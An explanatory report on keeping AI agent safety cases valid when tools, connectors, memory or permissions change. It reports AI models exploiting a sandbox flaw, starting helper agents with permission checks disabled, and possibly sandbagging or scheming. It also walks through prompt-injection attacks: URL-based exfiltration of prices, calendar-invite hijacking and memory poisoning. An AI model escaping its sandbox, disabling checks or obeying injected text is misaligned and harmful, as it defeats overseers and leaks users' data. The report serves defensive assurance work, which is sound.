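# Re-assuring AI systems when tools, integrations and agent scaffolds change

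## Safety arguments and the parts of an AI agent

Re-assuring an AI system means checking whether its safety case still holds after something about the system has changed. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. A change can undermine the safety case even if the AI model stays the same, because the case also relies on statements about what the system can read, what it can do and who is monitoring it. A company can make one of those statements false by connecting its assistant to a calendar, switching on a feature that stores past conversations, or no longer asking staff to approve each step.

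### What a safety case contains

Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, trace safety cases to British nuclear power, which adopted them in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil and the railways adopted them after disasters in the late 1980s, and high-rise housing did so after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. A regulator sets the goal, and the people who build and run the system have to show how they meet it, because they know the system best.

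Habli and colleagues concede that industries adopted safety cases because they look sensible, and that critics find little solid evidence that they work. A safety case can also become mere paperwork, a danger identified in the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft.

AI companies and institutes took up the method from about 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) complain that much of this newer work justifies a single decision to release a model, whereas safety engineers maintain a case from first design to decommissioning. A related dispute is whether the claim should cover the model or the whole system. The engineers' practice seems better for any system whose surroundings keep changing, because if nobody reopens the case after release, nobody will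 notice how a new tool has affected it.

A safety case contains claims, evidence and arguments. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular thing, and evidence as an artefact, such as a test report, that establishes facts. The argument is the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim, and it explains why the evidence should make anyone believe the claim.

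A safety case also includes context and assumptions. Context specifies what a claim covers, including the system version and users, and defines its terms. An assumption is a statement that the case treats as true without supporting it, sometimes because another party has to settle it. Adelard, which makes software for writing safety cases, suggests making such assumptions explicit. This situation is common when one company supplies the model and another uses it. Here, "premise" means any statement the argument relies on, whether the case supports it or assumes it.

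A defeater is a reason why a step in a safety argument may fail. Suppose a test report shows that an assistant refused every improper request. One possible defeater is that the testers miscounted, which would make the evidence wrong. Another is that they counted correctly but used settings that no customer uses, so the inference from the test results to customers' use may not hold. The second kind is easy to miss because nothing in the report is wrong.

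### How Goal Structuring Notation draws the argument

Safety engineers often draw their arguments as diagrams, commonly in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional body, publishes the current rules in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021).

A drawing starts at the top with a rectangle, called a goal, which contains the overall claim. Rectangles beneath it contain the supporting claims. A parallelogram between the two levels, called a strategy, may be included to describe the reasoning briefly, for instance "argument by appeal to elimination of all hazards". Circles at the bottom, called solutions, each point to an item of evidence such as a fault tree. Lines with solid arrowheads run from each claim down to its support. Lines with hollow arrowheads run sideways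 to context boxes, ovals marked A for assumptions and ovals marked J for justifications. A hollow diamond under a claim means the author has deliberately left it undeveloped.

The lines may never form a loop, because a claim would then support itself. Context and assumptions apply to everything below the point where the author attaches them, so they don't need to be repeated further down. A justification applies only to its own box. If an assumption near the top turns out to be false, for instance after a change, the whole branch beneath it is in doubt, including circles that contain good test results.

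Version 3 of the standard added ways to split a large argument into modules and to draw challenges to it. In a formal vocabulary for GSN published by fortiss, a German research institute, a defeater is itself a goal or a solution, and it can challenge any element, including the context and the assumptions. An argument written in GSN is not necessarily true. SCSC is explicit that the notation only documents what somebody asserts, so that others can find the weak step and object to it.

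### What an agent consists of

An agent is a model with a scaffold and tools that takes several steps towards a goal. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts until it finishes or needs a person. Its example is an assistant that reads photographs of receipts from a business trip, categorises the expenses and submits them. If the expense system flags a hotel bill, the assistant may ask whether to look up the company's policy.

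Anthropic divides an agent into a model, a harness, tools and an environment. The environment is where the agent runs and which files, websites and systems it can reach from there. The agent's behaviour depends on all four parts. A slightly finer division is useful for a safety argument.

The model is the part of an agent produced by training. The scaffold is the software around it that builds the model's prompts, calls the model repeatedly, splits up tasks and passes results on. These terms are not used consistently. In the post on trustworthy agents, "harness" means the instructions and guardrails the model works under, while in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, "harness" and "scaffold" both mean the software that handles inputs and tool calls. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) is devoted to this confusion. Anyone who tests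 an agent tests the scaffold and the model together, as Anthropic's engineers point out, so a test score applies to the combination.

A tool is a function the model can call to read or change something outside itself. An integration is any plugin, connector, skill or tool server added to the system, often written by a third party. Memory is text or data that the system stores in one session and reads back in a later one. Permissions determine which actions the agent may take. In Anthropic's products, a user can set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so that the agent can read a calendar freely but must ask before sending an invitation. Human approval is required for actions set to "needs approval", and it depends on people as well as software. Anthropic reports that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts, so its coding product offers a mode in which the user approves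 a whole plan at the start.

The exact combination of all these is the configuration.

### The Model Context Protocol

Most integrations now connect to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking models to tools and data. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 and later donated it to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* calls it the de facto standard. When the maintainers released a new version in July 2026, they reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

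Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes three roles, the host, the client and the server. The host is the application the person uses. It creates clients, each of which connects to exactly one server, and a server offers tools and data from sources such as a database or a file store. The host keeps the full conversation, enforces permissions and handles consent. A server should not have access to the whole conversation or to the other servers.

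For a tool call, the client first asks the server for its list of tools, and the server returns a name, a description and an input format for each. The model reads these, picks a tool and fills in the inputs. The client then sends the call and passes the result back to the model. In the specification's example, the model calls a weather tool with "New York" and gets back a temperature and "partly cloudy". Servers can also offer resources, such as file contents, and prompts. The model controls the use of tools, while the application manages resources and the user picks prompts from a menu.

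Several rules in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) bear on a safety case:

- The list of tools may change over time. A server that supports change notices should send one, but only to clients that have subscribed.
- There should always be a person who can refuse a tool call. "Should" marks a recommendation in the specification, and the overview of the Model Context Protocol concedes that the protocol cannot itself enforce its principles of consent and safety.
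- A server may attach labels to a tool, for instance that it only reads and never writes. Clients must treat such labels as untrusted unless they trust the server.

The last rule exists because a server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files, as the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) explained in a March blog post. They added that most clients in practice treat a server as trusted once it is installed and make no finer distinctions. So a label is weak evidence for a premise about what a tool can do. For a guarantee, the maintainers point to network controls and sandboxing, which means running the software in a sealed-off environment.

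As of the July release, the protocol is "stateless", which means that every request carries all the information needed to process it. The system around the protocol can still store information between requests. For example, a server that runs a shopping cart gives the model an identifier for the cart, and the model includes it in later calls. The server stores the cart's contents, and the identifier stays valid across connections.

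### What can change without retraining, and who changes it

Everything in the configuration except the model can change without changing the model's weights. Four parties contribute to the configuration. The developer trains and supplies the model. The platform operator runs the product or store through which people get integrations. The integration supplier writes and maintains an integration, and the deployer puts the configured system to use. One company may have several of these roles.

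| Part | A change that leaves the model alone | Who usually makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | New standing instructions; a task split among several copies of the model | Platform operator, or a deployer that builds its own |
| Integrations and tools | A new connector | Deployer's administrator, or an employee |
| Integrations and tools | A new or altered function on a server already connected | Integration supplier |
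| Memory | Storage between sessions switched on | Platform operator or deployer |
| Memory | A new stored entry | The agent itself, in ordinary use |
| Permissions | "Needs approval" becomes "always allow" | Administrator or user |
| Human approval | Staff approve a plan instead of each step, or stop reading closely | Deployer, or the staff without telling anyone |

Some of these changes spread quickly. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* describes a setup in which an administrator authorises a connector once and employees inherit access to it at their first login. Other changes happen out of the deployer's sight, because MCP is designed to let servers and clients evolve independently. This is convenient for programmers but causes difficulties for whoever signed the safety case.

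The model can also change. Lee and colleagues point out that many applications depend on a model that another company maintains and may update without notice, so the system's owner cannot freeze the version it assured, the way aircraft makers freeze their software after certification. They also count wider tool access among the changes that invalidate old evidence. People tend to run new tests when the model changes, but they may see adding a connector as a routine office task that needs no testing.

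### An assistant that searches company documents

Suppose a company gives its employees an assistant that answers questions from internal documents. An outside developer supplies the model. The scaffold gives the model the employee's question and one tool, a search function that returns passages from the company's document store. The assistant has no access to the web, email or the customer database. It shows its answer on the screen and takes no further action, and none of the conversation is kept after the employee closes the window.

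The company's claim is that the assistant will neither leak a confidential document nor wrongly alter a record. As context, "leak" means that the contents reach someone outside the company, and a "record" is an entry in any of its business systems. The argument has five premises:

- P1: the model behaved safely in tests of this configuration.
- P2: everything it reads was written by employees.
- P3: it can send nothing out and change nothing.
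- P4: every session starts without memory.
- P5: a person reads each answer before anything is done with it.

In GSN, the claim goes in the top rectangle, with the two definitions in context boxes beside it. The strategy below might read "argument over each route by which a document could get out or a record could change". P1, P3 and P4 are also rectangles, because the company has evidence for them: a test report under P1, the list of tools and their permissions under P3, and the storage settings under P4. P2 and P5 are better drawn as assumptions, which are ovals marked A, because nobody has checked who wrote every file in the store and nobody measures how carefully employees read.

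P3 rules out the assistant itself sending a document or editing a record, so it can cause harm only through a person. For example, an employee drafting a letter to a customer could paste in an answer that quotes a confidential plan, or copy a wrong figure from the screen into an account. P5 is the check on this kind of harm, and the other three premises are meant to make bad answers rare in the first place. P1 offers direct evidence of how the model answers. P2 addresses prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read and the model follows them; if only employees write the documents, no outsider can plant instructions there. P4 prevents the damage from one bad session from carrying over into the next.

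Some defeaters exist before anything changes. The testers may have asked short, tidy questions, while employees paste in whole email threads. Somebody may have saved a supplier's brochure in the document store, which would make P2 false from the first day. A hurried employee may skim. A careful company would add these defeaters to the drawing and answer them, for example by searching the store for outside files.

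P1 also has a qualification that the others lack, "of this configuration". The testers observed the model with one search tool, documents written by employees and no memory, so the test report describes the model under those conditions.

If the model stays the same but something around it changes, such as a connector, a memory feature or a permission, which of the five premises still hold?

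## Whether the safety claim covers the model or the whole system

The answer depends on what the safety claim is about. A company could make three different claims about an assistant:

- A model claim is about the trained weights alone, for example "this model cannot work out how to break into a payroll server".
- A configuration claim is about the whole configuration, for example "this assistant has no means of reaching the payroll server".
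- An in-use claim adds the people, documents and working habits around the configuration, for example "nobody's salary will leak through this assistant this year".

The company with the document assistant made an in-use claim, and a model claim supports it only with further premises. Suppose the developer finds that the model cannot discover the password of a payroll server. That finding gives little assurance if somebody has pasted the password into the assistant's standing instructions. The company has to make two assumptions to apply the model claim to its configuration: that the developer's tests elicited as much capability from the model as its own scaffold and tools will, and that nothing in the configuration supplies what the model lacked. It has to make three more to apply the claim to the assistant in use: that employees' requests resemble the test requests, that nobody alters the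 settings, and that people check answers as carefully as the safety case requires.

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls work on the model "upstream" and work on its use "downstream". Safety engineers traditionally work downstream. For example, they assess a self-driving car for particular road layouts and speed limits. Frontier AI researchers usually work upstream, asking whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb, whoever is using it.

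### DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not scheme

In May 2025 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerns scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that the developer did not intend. Its top claim is that the model, in a given deployment, "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", so DeepMind does not have to prove that the model's aims are good.

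The argument has two branches. In the first, a misaligned model would need both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm. Stealth is the ability to get round oversight, and situational awareness is the ability to work out and use details of the setting the model runs in. In the second branch, Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two. If both branches hold, the conclusion follows, so any dispute has to be about the premises underneath:

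- People under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at hiding what they do.
- AI agents get at least as much oversight as employees, and resemble them enough for the comparison to hold. Together with the premise about people, this is why DeepMind sets the bar at "top human-level" stealth.
- A scheming model would also need at least basic situational awareness. DeepMind cites expert consensus.
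- The stealth tests call on the skills that real scheming would need, and the model does worse on them than people do.
- A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic situational awareness, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fails them.

There are five stealth tests and eleven awareness tests. In one stealth test, the model handles customer support tickets and can work faster by breaking the rules, while a separate system makes occasional checks. In one awareness test, a settings file limits how much the model can write, and the model succeeds only if it notices the limit and edits the file.

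Google used the same argument for Gemini 3 Pro. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) reports that the model solved three of eleven situational awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges. Outside testers had found the model substantially prone to strategic deception in certain limited circumstances, but Google judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth and situational awareness. That judgment depends heavily on whether a deployed system has only the abilities that the model showed in the tests.

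### The outside review

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines the safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, with little input from DeepMind. They used Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield had developed with John Rushby and which accepts a safety case only when no credible doubt remains that could change its conclusion. The reviewers searched for defeaters (reasons the argument might fail), wrote counter-arguments, and asked whether each test result would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false.

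It was unclear whether the "AI model" in the top claim meant the language model alone or also included scaffolds, long-term memory, tools and guardrails. DeepMind had not specified how autonomously the system would work or how many copies would run. "Internal deployment" could have meant one laboratory or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees.

So the reviewers drew up their own description with eleven components, only one of which is the language model. Others assemble the prompt, store memory, run tools, control access, monitor actions and keep logs. Two are human roles, one setting the tasks and one reviewing the results.

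Once the system has these parts, situational awareness no longer depends on the model alone. Training may give a model general knowledge of how companies test AI, but a system prompt can name the team and the project, a search tool can return a page about the monitoring, and a memory feature can let an agent add to its notes across sessions. A scaffold can also contribute to stealth by combining file reads and settings changes that each look harmless to a monitor. If an engineer gives the agent a privileged account, the agent may not have to work anything out. A model could therefore stay below both of DeepMind's thresholds while a system built on it crossed them.

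This logic seems right to me, but Barrett and colleagues overstate the point when they call the language model the only component DeepMind tested.

The awareness tests ran the model as an agent on a Linux computer with access to its own settings, and for Gemini 3 Pro Google added scaffolds that made the model reason in steps and reflect. The tests therefore covered more than the model alone, but most lasted a single session, so memory could not build up, and DeepMind did not show that the test setup matched the prompts, tools and permissions of an actual deployment. The reviewers identified this gap but ran no experiments of their own to measure it. Experiments that change only the scaffold can measure it.

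The reviewers were most critical of the comparison with employees. DeepMind's diagram lists "threat modelling and examples" as support for it, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of assertion. They offered two counterexamples, neither of which required anyone to hide anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, bad software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes, costing the firm over $460 million.

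CrowdStrike is a better example than Knight Capital, whose loss was less than half the reviewers' billion-dollar threshold for severe harm. Both events were also accidents, while most of DeepMind's text is about scheming. But DeepMind worded its top claim to cover any severe harm, so the CrowdStrike case counts against that claim.

The reviewers were less critical of the tests, finding moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro fails the tasks DeepMind designed but only weak evidence that it lacks the same abilities in deployment. Nine of the eleven awareness tests depend on noticing that a settings file needs editing, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. DeepMind also had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model does badly on purpose. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) now has a heading for evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance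 in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

Barrett and colleagues held the safety case to the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or meant it as research. If it was research, some of their criticisms fault it for not doing something it was not meant to do. The missing system description is a problem either way. DeepMind expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months but did not explain how a new scaffold would affect it, so someone who adds a memory feature in the second month cannot tell whether the case still applies.

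Describing real deployments takes a lot of work. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. The analysis took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and produced 60 pages on nine routes to catastrophe. Working with real deployments revealed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed.

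### Safety as a property of the system in use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor went further in March 2024, in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*. They argue that, with a few exceptions, safety questions about a model are meaningless unless they specify a context. Their best example is phishing. A phishing email is an ordinary email with a link, and the harmful part is the web page the link opens. A model that writes the email never sees that page, so a developer could stop it from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. Email scanners and lists of blocked addresses are better defences, and they are outside the model.

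The argument is mainly about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it applies less strongly to accidents and prompt injection. The argument also depends on how much context the model has, which varies with the configuration. An agent that both writes the email and builds the web page has the context to refuse, but an attacker can remove that context by splitting the work between two sessions.

They also concede that some material is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children, and that training models to refuse such requests is important. A refusal trained into the model also reaches deployers who have no safety staff. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements either way don't help. Cullen's position is more useful for writing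 a safety case because it lets the writer decide risk by risk.

The BIG argument of Habli and colleagues provides a place for both. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded", and the argument has four parts:

- An ethics argument weighs safety against other values, such as privacy and fairness.
- A system safety argument covers hazards in the wider system and the controls on them, including monitoring and human oversight.
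- A purpose-specific model argument covers a model trained for one job, such as spotting pedestrians.
- A general-purpose model argument covers the abilities and guardrails of a model that its developer trained without a particular system in mind.

The parts of a safety case have to connect. In one example, an AI system recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care, and a clinician worries that it will recommend a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for a patient whose blood pressure is already high. An engineer can penalise the model for that recommendation during training. The safety case should let a reader trace the penalty back to the clinical danger.

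For the document assistant, the developer's general tests would go in the general-purpose model argument. The premises about documents, permissions, memory and readers (P2 to P5) would go in the system safety argument. P1 is harder to place because it concerns the model but is tied to one configuration. If somebody adds a connector, both P1 and the system argument need to be reviewed. The BIG argument, a way of organising a safety case, makes that connection easier to see, but Habli and colleagues illustrate it with examples and do not test whether it catches more mistakes.

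### When tests of the model can cover many configurations

A developer cannot test every configuration its customers might build, but it can test the model with a stronger setup than they are likely to use and leave a margin for error. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) takes this approach. Google tries to apply suitable scaffolding, computing power and other aids so that its tests also reflect systems people will probably build with the model. It sets "alert thresholds" somewhat below the ability levels it considers critical, to leave time before the next assessment.

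The reasoning fits in one line. Let *a(s)* be the ability that the model reaches with setup *s*, meaning its scaffold, tools, memory and computing time. Let *s\** be the test setup, *d* the margin and *T* the ability at which severe harm becomes possible. The test covers every setup *s* in use if

*a(s)* ≤ *a(s\*)* + *d* < *T*.

In Google's hacking tests, Gemini 3 Pro could run commands and programs and search the web. It had between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and needed only one success. It solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, which put it over the alert threshold. It solved none of 13 harder challenges from start to finish, so Google concluded that it was still below the critical level. Few customers would give an agent 200 attempts at a task, so a single result like this can stand in for tests of many weaker configurations.

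The left half of the inequality fails if some setup in use beats the test setup by more than the margin. This could happen if somebody invents a better scaffold after the tests, a memory feature lets an agent build on weeks of work, or a new tool performs the step that the model could not. Sandbagging would make *a(s\*)* too low from the start.

The right half can also fail, because *T* depends on the configuration. DeepMind set its threshold at top human-level stealth, assuming that agents get as much oversight as employees. If a deployer stops reviewing an agent's work, a less stealthy agent can do the same damage, so *T* falls even though the model is no more capable. Giving the agent a privileged account similarly lowers *T*, because the agent no longer needs an ability that the tests measured.

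The bound also works only for claims about what a model cannot do. P1, the claim that the model behaved safely, is about what the model tends to do. Such claims have no obvious strongest test setup, because a scaffold that makes the model better at finding files might make it either more or less careful with them.

Google ties repeat assessments to changes in the model. After the first release, it considers a new assessment when a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and it defines versions of a model by the training run they come from. It may test more often if rapid progress reduces the margin, and it may update its safety cases after incidents. But the stated triggers for a new assessment do not include a new connector or memory feature, even though Google expects AI to speed up its own research through "systems of models integrated with workflows,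 rather than the model alone".

A good bound from the developer could save the company with the document assistant much of the work of testing for dangerous skills. It does not support P2 to P5, which are not about the model's abilities.

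## Which premises a new tool, connector or memory can make false

P2 to P5 depend on the company's own settings, documents and staff, and they can fail for different reasons. To find out which change endangers which premise, it helps to sort premises by what has to stay the same for them to hold. Five kinds cover most system-level arguments:

- An inability premise is that the system could not do the harmful thing even if it tried. DeepMind's claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities needed for scheming is an example.
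- An access premise is that the system has no route to the thing it might harm. P3, that the assistant can send nothing out and change nothing, is one.
- An input premise is that the system reads only material from trusted sources, as in P2.
- A coverage premise is that the safeguards see everything relevant. P5 is one, with an employee as the safeguard.
- A test premise is that the tests resemble the use. The company needs one before it can rely on P1.

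P4, that every session starts without memory, concerns both access and input. The assistant cannot write anything that outlasts a session, so nothing from an old session can become input to a new one. Lee and colleagues, who sort safety claims into assertions, constraints and capabilities, also expect their types to overlap.

### How each kind fails

An inability premise becomes false when a change supplies what the system lacked, for example ready-made attack code in a new tool. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* adds that developers are deliberately building some of the abilities these premises rule out, such as situational awareness, to make products more useful. The reviewers therefore want a safety case to specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

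Access premises depend on permissions, network rules and the list of tools. A new connector or a wider permission can make one false, and the change is usually easy to see. A more capable model can make one false only if software enforces the limit and the model can defeat that software. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that an outside partner caught the model exploiting a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated this as low severity. So an access premise may depend on an unstated inability premise that the agent cannot break out of its sandbox.

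An input premise fails as soon as an outsider can write text that reaches the model. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* that some tools cannot work without such text. An email summariser, for example, would be of little use if it read only trusted mail.

A safeguard covers only the text and actions that reach it and that it recognises. A new channel can stop them from reaching it. If the company scans only the answers on employees' screens, the scanner misses any email that the assistant sends. An agent can also open such a channel itself. Anthropic's internal monitoring found very rare cases of its model starting helper agents with permission checks disabled.

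The second requirement can fail when an existing safeguard has to handle text from a new source. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) planted hostile instructions in files, settings and command output, then tested five defences on a subset of tasks where agents were especially vulnerable. The attacks succeeded 58.2% of the time without any defence, and about 44% of the time with Qwen Guard or Llama Guard, two classifiers designed for chat.

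Almost any change can affect a premise that a test relies on. Anthropic mostly runs its alignment tests on the model with various scaffolds and system prompts, rather than on specific products such as the Claude app. It says it does not focus on differences in behaviour caused by changes to those products. A deployer that cites these tests needs a separate reason to think its own configuration will behave the same way.

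### Indirect prompt injection

P2 guards against indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants text for the assistant to read and never talks to it. In Anthropic's example, an email contains a hidden instruction to forward the last month of internal messages to a certain address. If a user asks an agent to summarise the inbox and the attack works, the agent forwards the messages as though the user had asked it to, and the attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes.

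The attack is possible because the model receives the user's request and outside material together as text in one prompt. Labels can mark which parts came from outside, but the model may still follow an instruction in those parts.

The user may not notice a successful attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which an attack usually had to cause a harmful action and leave no trace of it in the agent's final answer. In one scenario, the attack had to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could read the preceding conversation and knew the exact target action,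 so the paper treats these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

Newer models resist known attacks better. Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1, from September 2026, vary widely with the attacker and the setting:

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Success without injection safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of known attacks, up to 15 tries | 1.0% | Not reported |
| Coding, older adaptive attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% |
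| Coding, stronger adaptive attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Graphical computer use, adaptive attacker | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Web browsing, attacks developed against an older model | 2.64% | 0% |

The first row gives the chance of at least one success in 15 tries, and the others give the share of all attempts that succeeded. The safeguards are probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. For web browsing, a classifier also blocks dangerous actions. The adaptive attackers had 200 tries per scenario and had trained on the same scenarios, which real attackers could rarely do. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor in November.

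The coding figures are high because Anthropic's classifier against cybersecurity misuse diverts suspicious requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The stronger attacker's successes all came through the older model, which handled about 64% of the requests. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. A claim about Fable 5.1's own resistance would have held in this test, even though the product people use was vulnerable.

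A deployer also can't assume that a setting is safe because an earlier model did well in it. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported the opposite pattern for Claude Opus 4.6, where attacks failed in all 200 coding attempts but succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single try through a graphical interface. The February and September tests used different attacks, so the comparison is rough.

The Decoder reported that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, but also that OpenAI had conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved. When a premise about an assistant's inputs becomes false, a company can replace it with a claim that the assistant resists attacks, but that claim is probabilistic. If each hostile page the assistant reads has an independent chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that at least one of *n* pages succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 0.1%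 and *n* at 1,000, that is about 63%. Most assistants will read far fewer hostile pages, but someone has to estimate how many.

### Adding a web-page reader

Suppose the company gives its document assistant a tool that takes a web address and returns the text of the page, and changes nothing else. Employees want the tool so they can compare internal plans with competitors' announcements.

P2 is now false because strangers write web pages. According to Anthropic, every page, embedded document, advertisement and dynamically loaded script could carry hostile instructions.

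P3 seems to survive, since the tool only fetches pages. But to fetch a page, the tool has to send the page's address to the server that hosts it, and the model writes the address. An attack could go like this:

1. An employee asks the assistant to compare a confidential pricing plan with a competitor's web page.
2. The assistant finds the plan and fetches the page. Hidden text on the page tells it to open a second page and to add the planned prices to the end of the address.
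3. The assistant requests that address.
4. The attacker's server returns a blank page and keeps the address in its log, including the prices.

By the time an employee reads the answer, the prices have left the company, even though the assistant sent no message. This kind of leak can happen without an attacker. While looking up a supplier, the assistant might include the code name of a planned takeover in a web address it requests, and the site's owner could read it.

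The other half of P3, that the assistant changes nothing, can also fail, because some sites act on a request as soon as it arrives. If the reader runs inside the company's network, opening an "approve" link on an internal page might approve an invoice.

The company could restrict the reader to addresses that an employee types. The model could then no longer compose an address that carries data out, which would restore most of P3. P2 would still be false, since a page the employee chose may contain hidden text. A short list of permitted sites would help with both premises if the company trusts everyone who can add content to those sites, including commenters and advertisers.

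### Adding a calendar and email connector

Suppose the company connects the assistant to employees' calendars and email instead of the page reader. P3 fails because the assistant can send messages and edit events. A calendar event also counts as a record under the safety case's definition.

P2 fails too, since anybody can send an employee an email or an invitation. Nassi, Cohen and Yair used one Google invitation to get Gemini to delete calendar events and send a user's emails out through the browser. They also got it to open the windows and turn on the boiler in an apartment with connected devices.

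P3 had protected the company against mistakes as well as attacks. When an assistant can only display text, confusing two people called Sam might do little harm, but an assistant with an email connector can send the pricing plan to the wrong one.

Permissions can limit the damage. If the connector can read mail and calendars but never send or edit, P3 may still hold, though P2 remains false. If each message needs approval, P3 depends on how carefully people review the messages. If a company installs both the connector and the page reader, the two tools together can also create routes that neither creates alone.

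### Switching on memory

For the third change, suppose the assistant has its original search tool and the platform operator switches on memory between sessions. This makes P4 false immediately, though the consequences may take longer to appear.

Suppose a supplier's brochure in the document store contains a hidden instruction to remember that the supplier has passed all security checks. On Monday, an employee asks the assistant for a summary of the brochure. The assistant writes a correct summary but also stores the false statement as a note. On Thursday, the employee asks which suppliers still need a security check. The scaffold loads the note into the prompt, so the assistant leaves the supplier off the list, and the employee has no reason to suspect the brochure.

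With memory, the hidden instruction can affect not only sessions in which the assistant reads the brochure but also any later session that loads the note, even after someone deletes the brochure. Likewise, if the assistant misreads a figure once and stores it, the wrong figure can return for months.

Memory also makes other changes harder to undo. If the company tries the web-page reader for a month and then removes it, the assistant again has only the tools that the testers examined, but it still has the notes it took from web pages, so P2 is still false. To return to the assured configuration, the company would have to clear the memory or at least find and delete those notes.

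Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, recommends separating temporary working notes from lasting knowledge, recording where each stored item came from, and limiting how long the system keeps it. The document assistant's scaffold could refuse to store anything from a file that an outsider wrote. That would support replacing P4 with the narrower premise that stored notes come only from employees. Nowaczyk does not report experiments on these recommendations, so the company would have to test whether its own filter works.

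### The test report after these changes

Each of the three changes also weakens P1, because the test report describes an assistant that the company no longer uses. During testing, the model had no opportunity to deal with a suspicious web page, choose between searching and sending, or act on an old note.

The results may carry over, but the company needs evidence that they do. When Nguyen and colleagues replayed successful attacks in two other scaffolds, only 22.4% worked again. Memory also makes testing harder, because each employee's assistant gradually acquires its own notes. After a few months there is no single configuration to test, so testers would have to choose a range of stored notes, including some hostile ones.

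### Hard cases

Some changes look harmless, or look like improvements, and they are a better test of the classification than an email connector.

Nowaczyk distinguishes read-only tools from simulators and from tools with real effects, which helps in judging what a tool can damage. The web-page reader shows why an engineer also has to ask who can write what the tool returns and who receives the request. A read-only lookup in the company's salary database seems to pass both checks, since employees write the entries and the request stays inside the company, so P2 and P3 would remain true. Yet the assistant could now put a colleague's salary into an answer, and an employee could paste it into a letter to a customer. None of the five premises limits which internal data the assistant may read, because that question seemed settled with the original search tool. Sorting premises into kinds only helps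 with premises that somebody has written down, so the company would have to add an access premise about salary data.

A supplier can also reword the description of a tool without changing the tool's code or permissions. The access premises still hold, but the model reads the description when it decides whether and how to call the tool, so the new wording can change the model's behaviour and weaken the test premise. If an outside supplier wrote the description, P2 was already false when the company connected the tool, even if the tool returns only employees' documents.

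Results from a related change suggest that wording can greatly affect how a model behaves. When Nguyen and colleagues added explicit warnings about injected instructions to the prompt, attack success on their vulnerable subset fell from 58.2% to 14.3%. The same warnings raised one model's task completion by 42.4 percentage points and lowered another's by 16.9. The warnings were written to change behaviour, so a routine edit to a tool description may have a much smaller effect. A company could reasonably rerun a few tests after a small edit and more after a rewrite.

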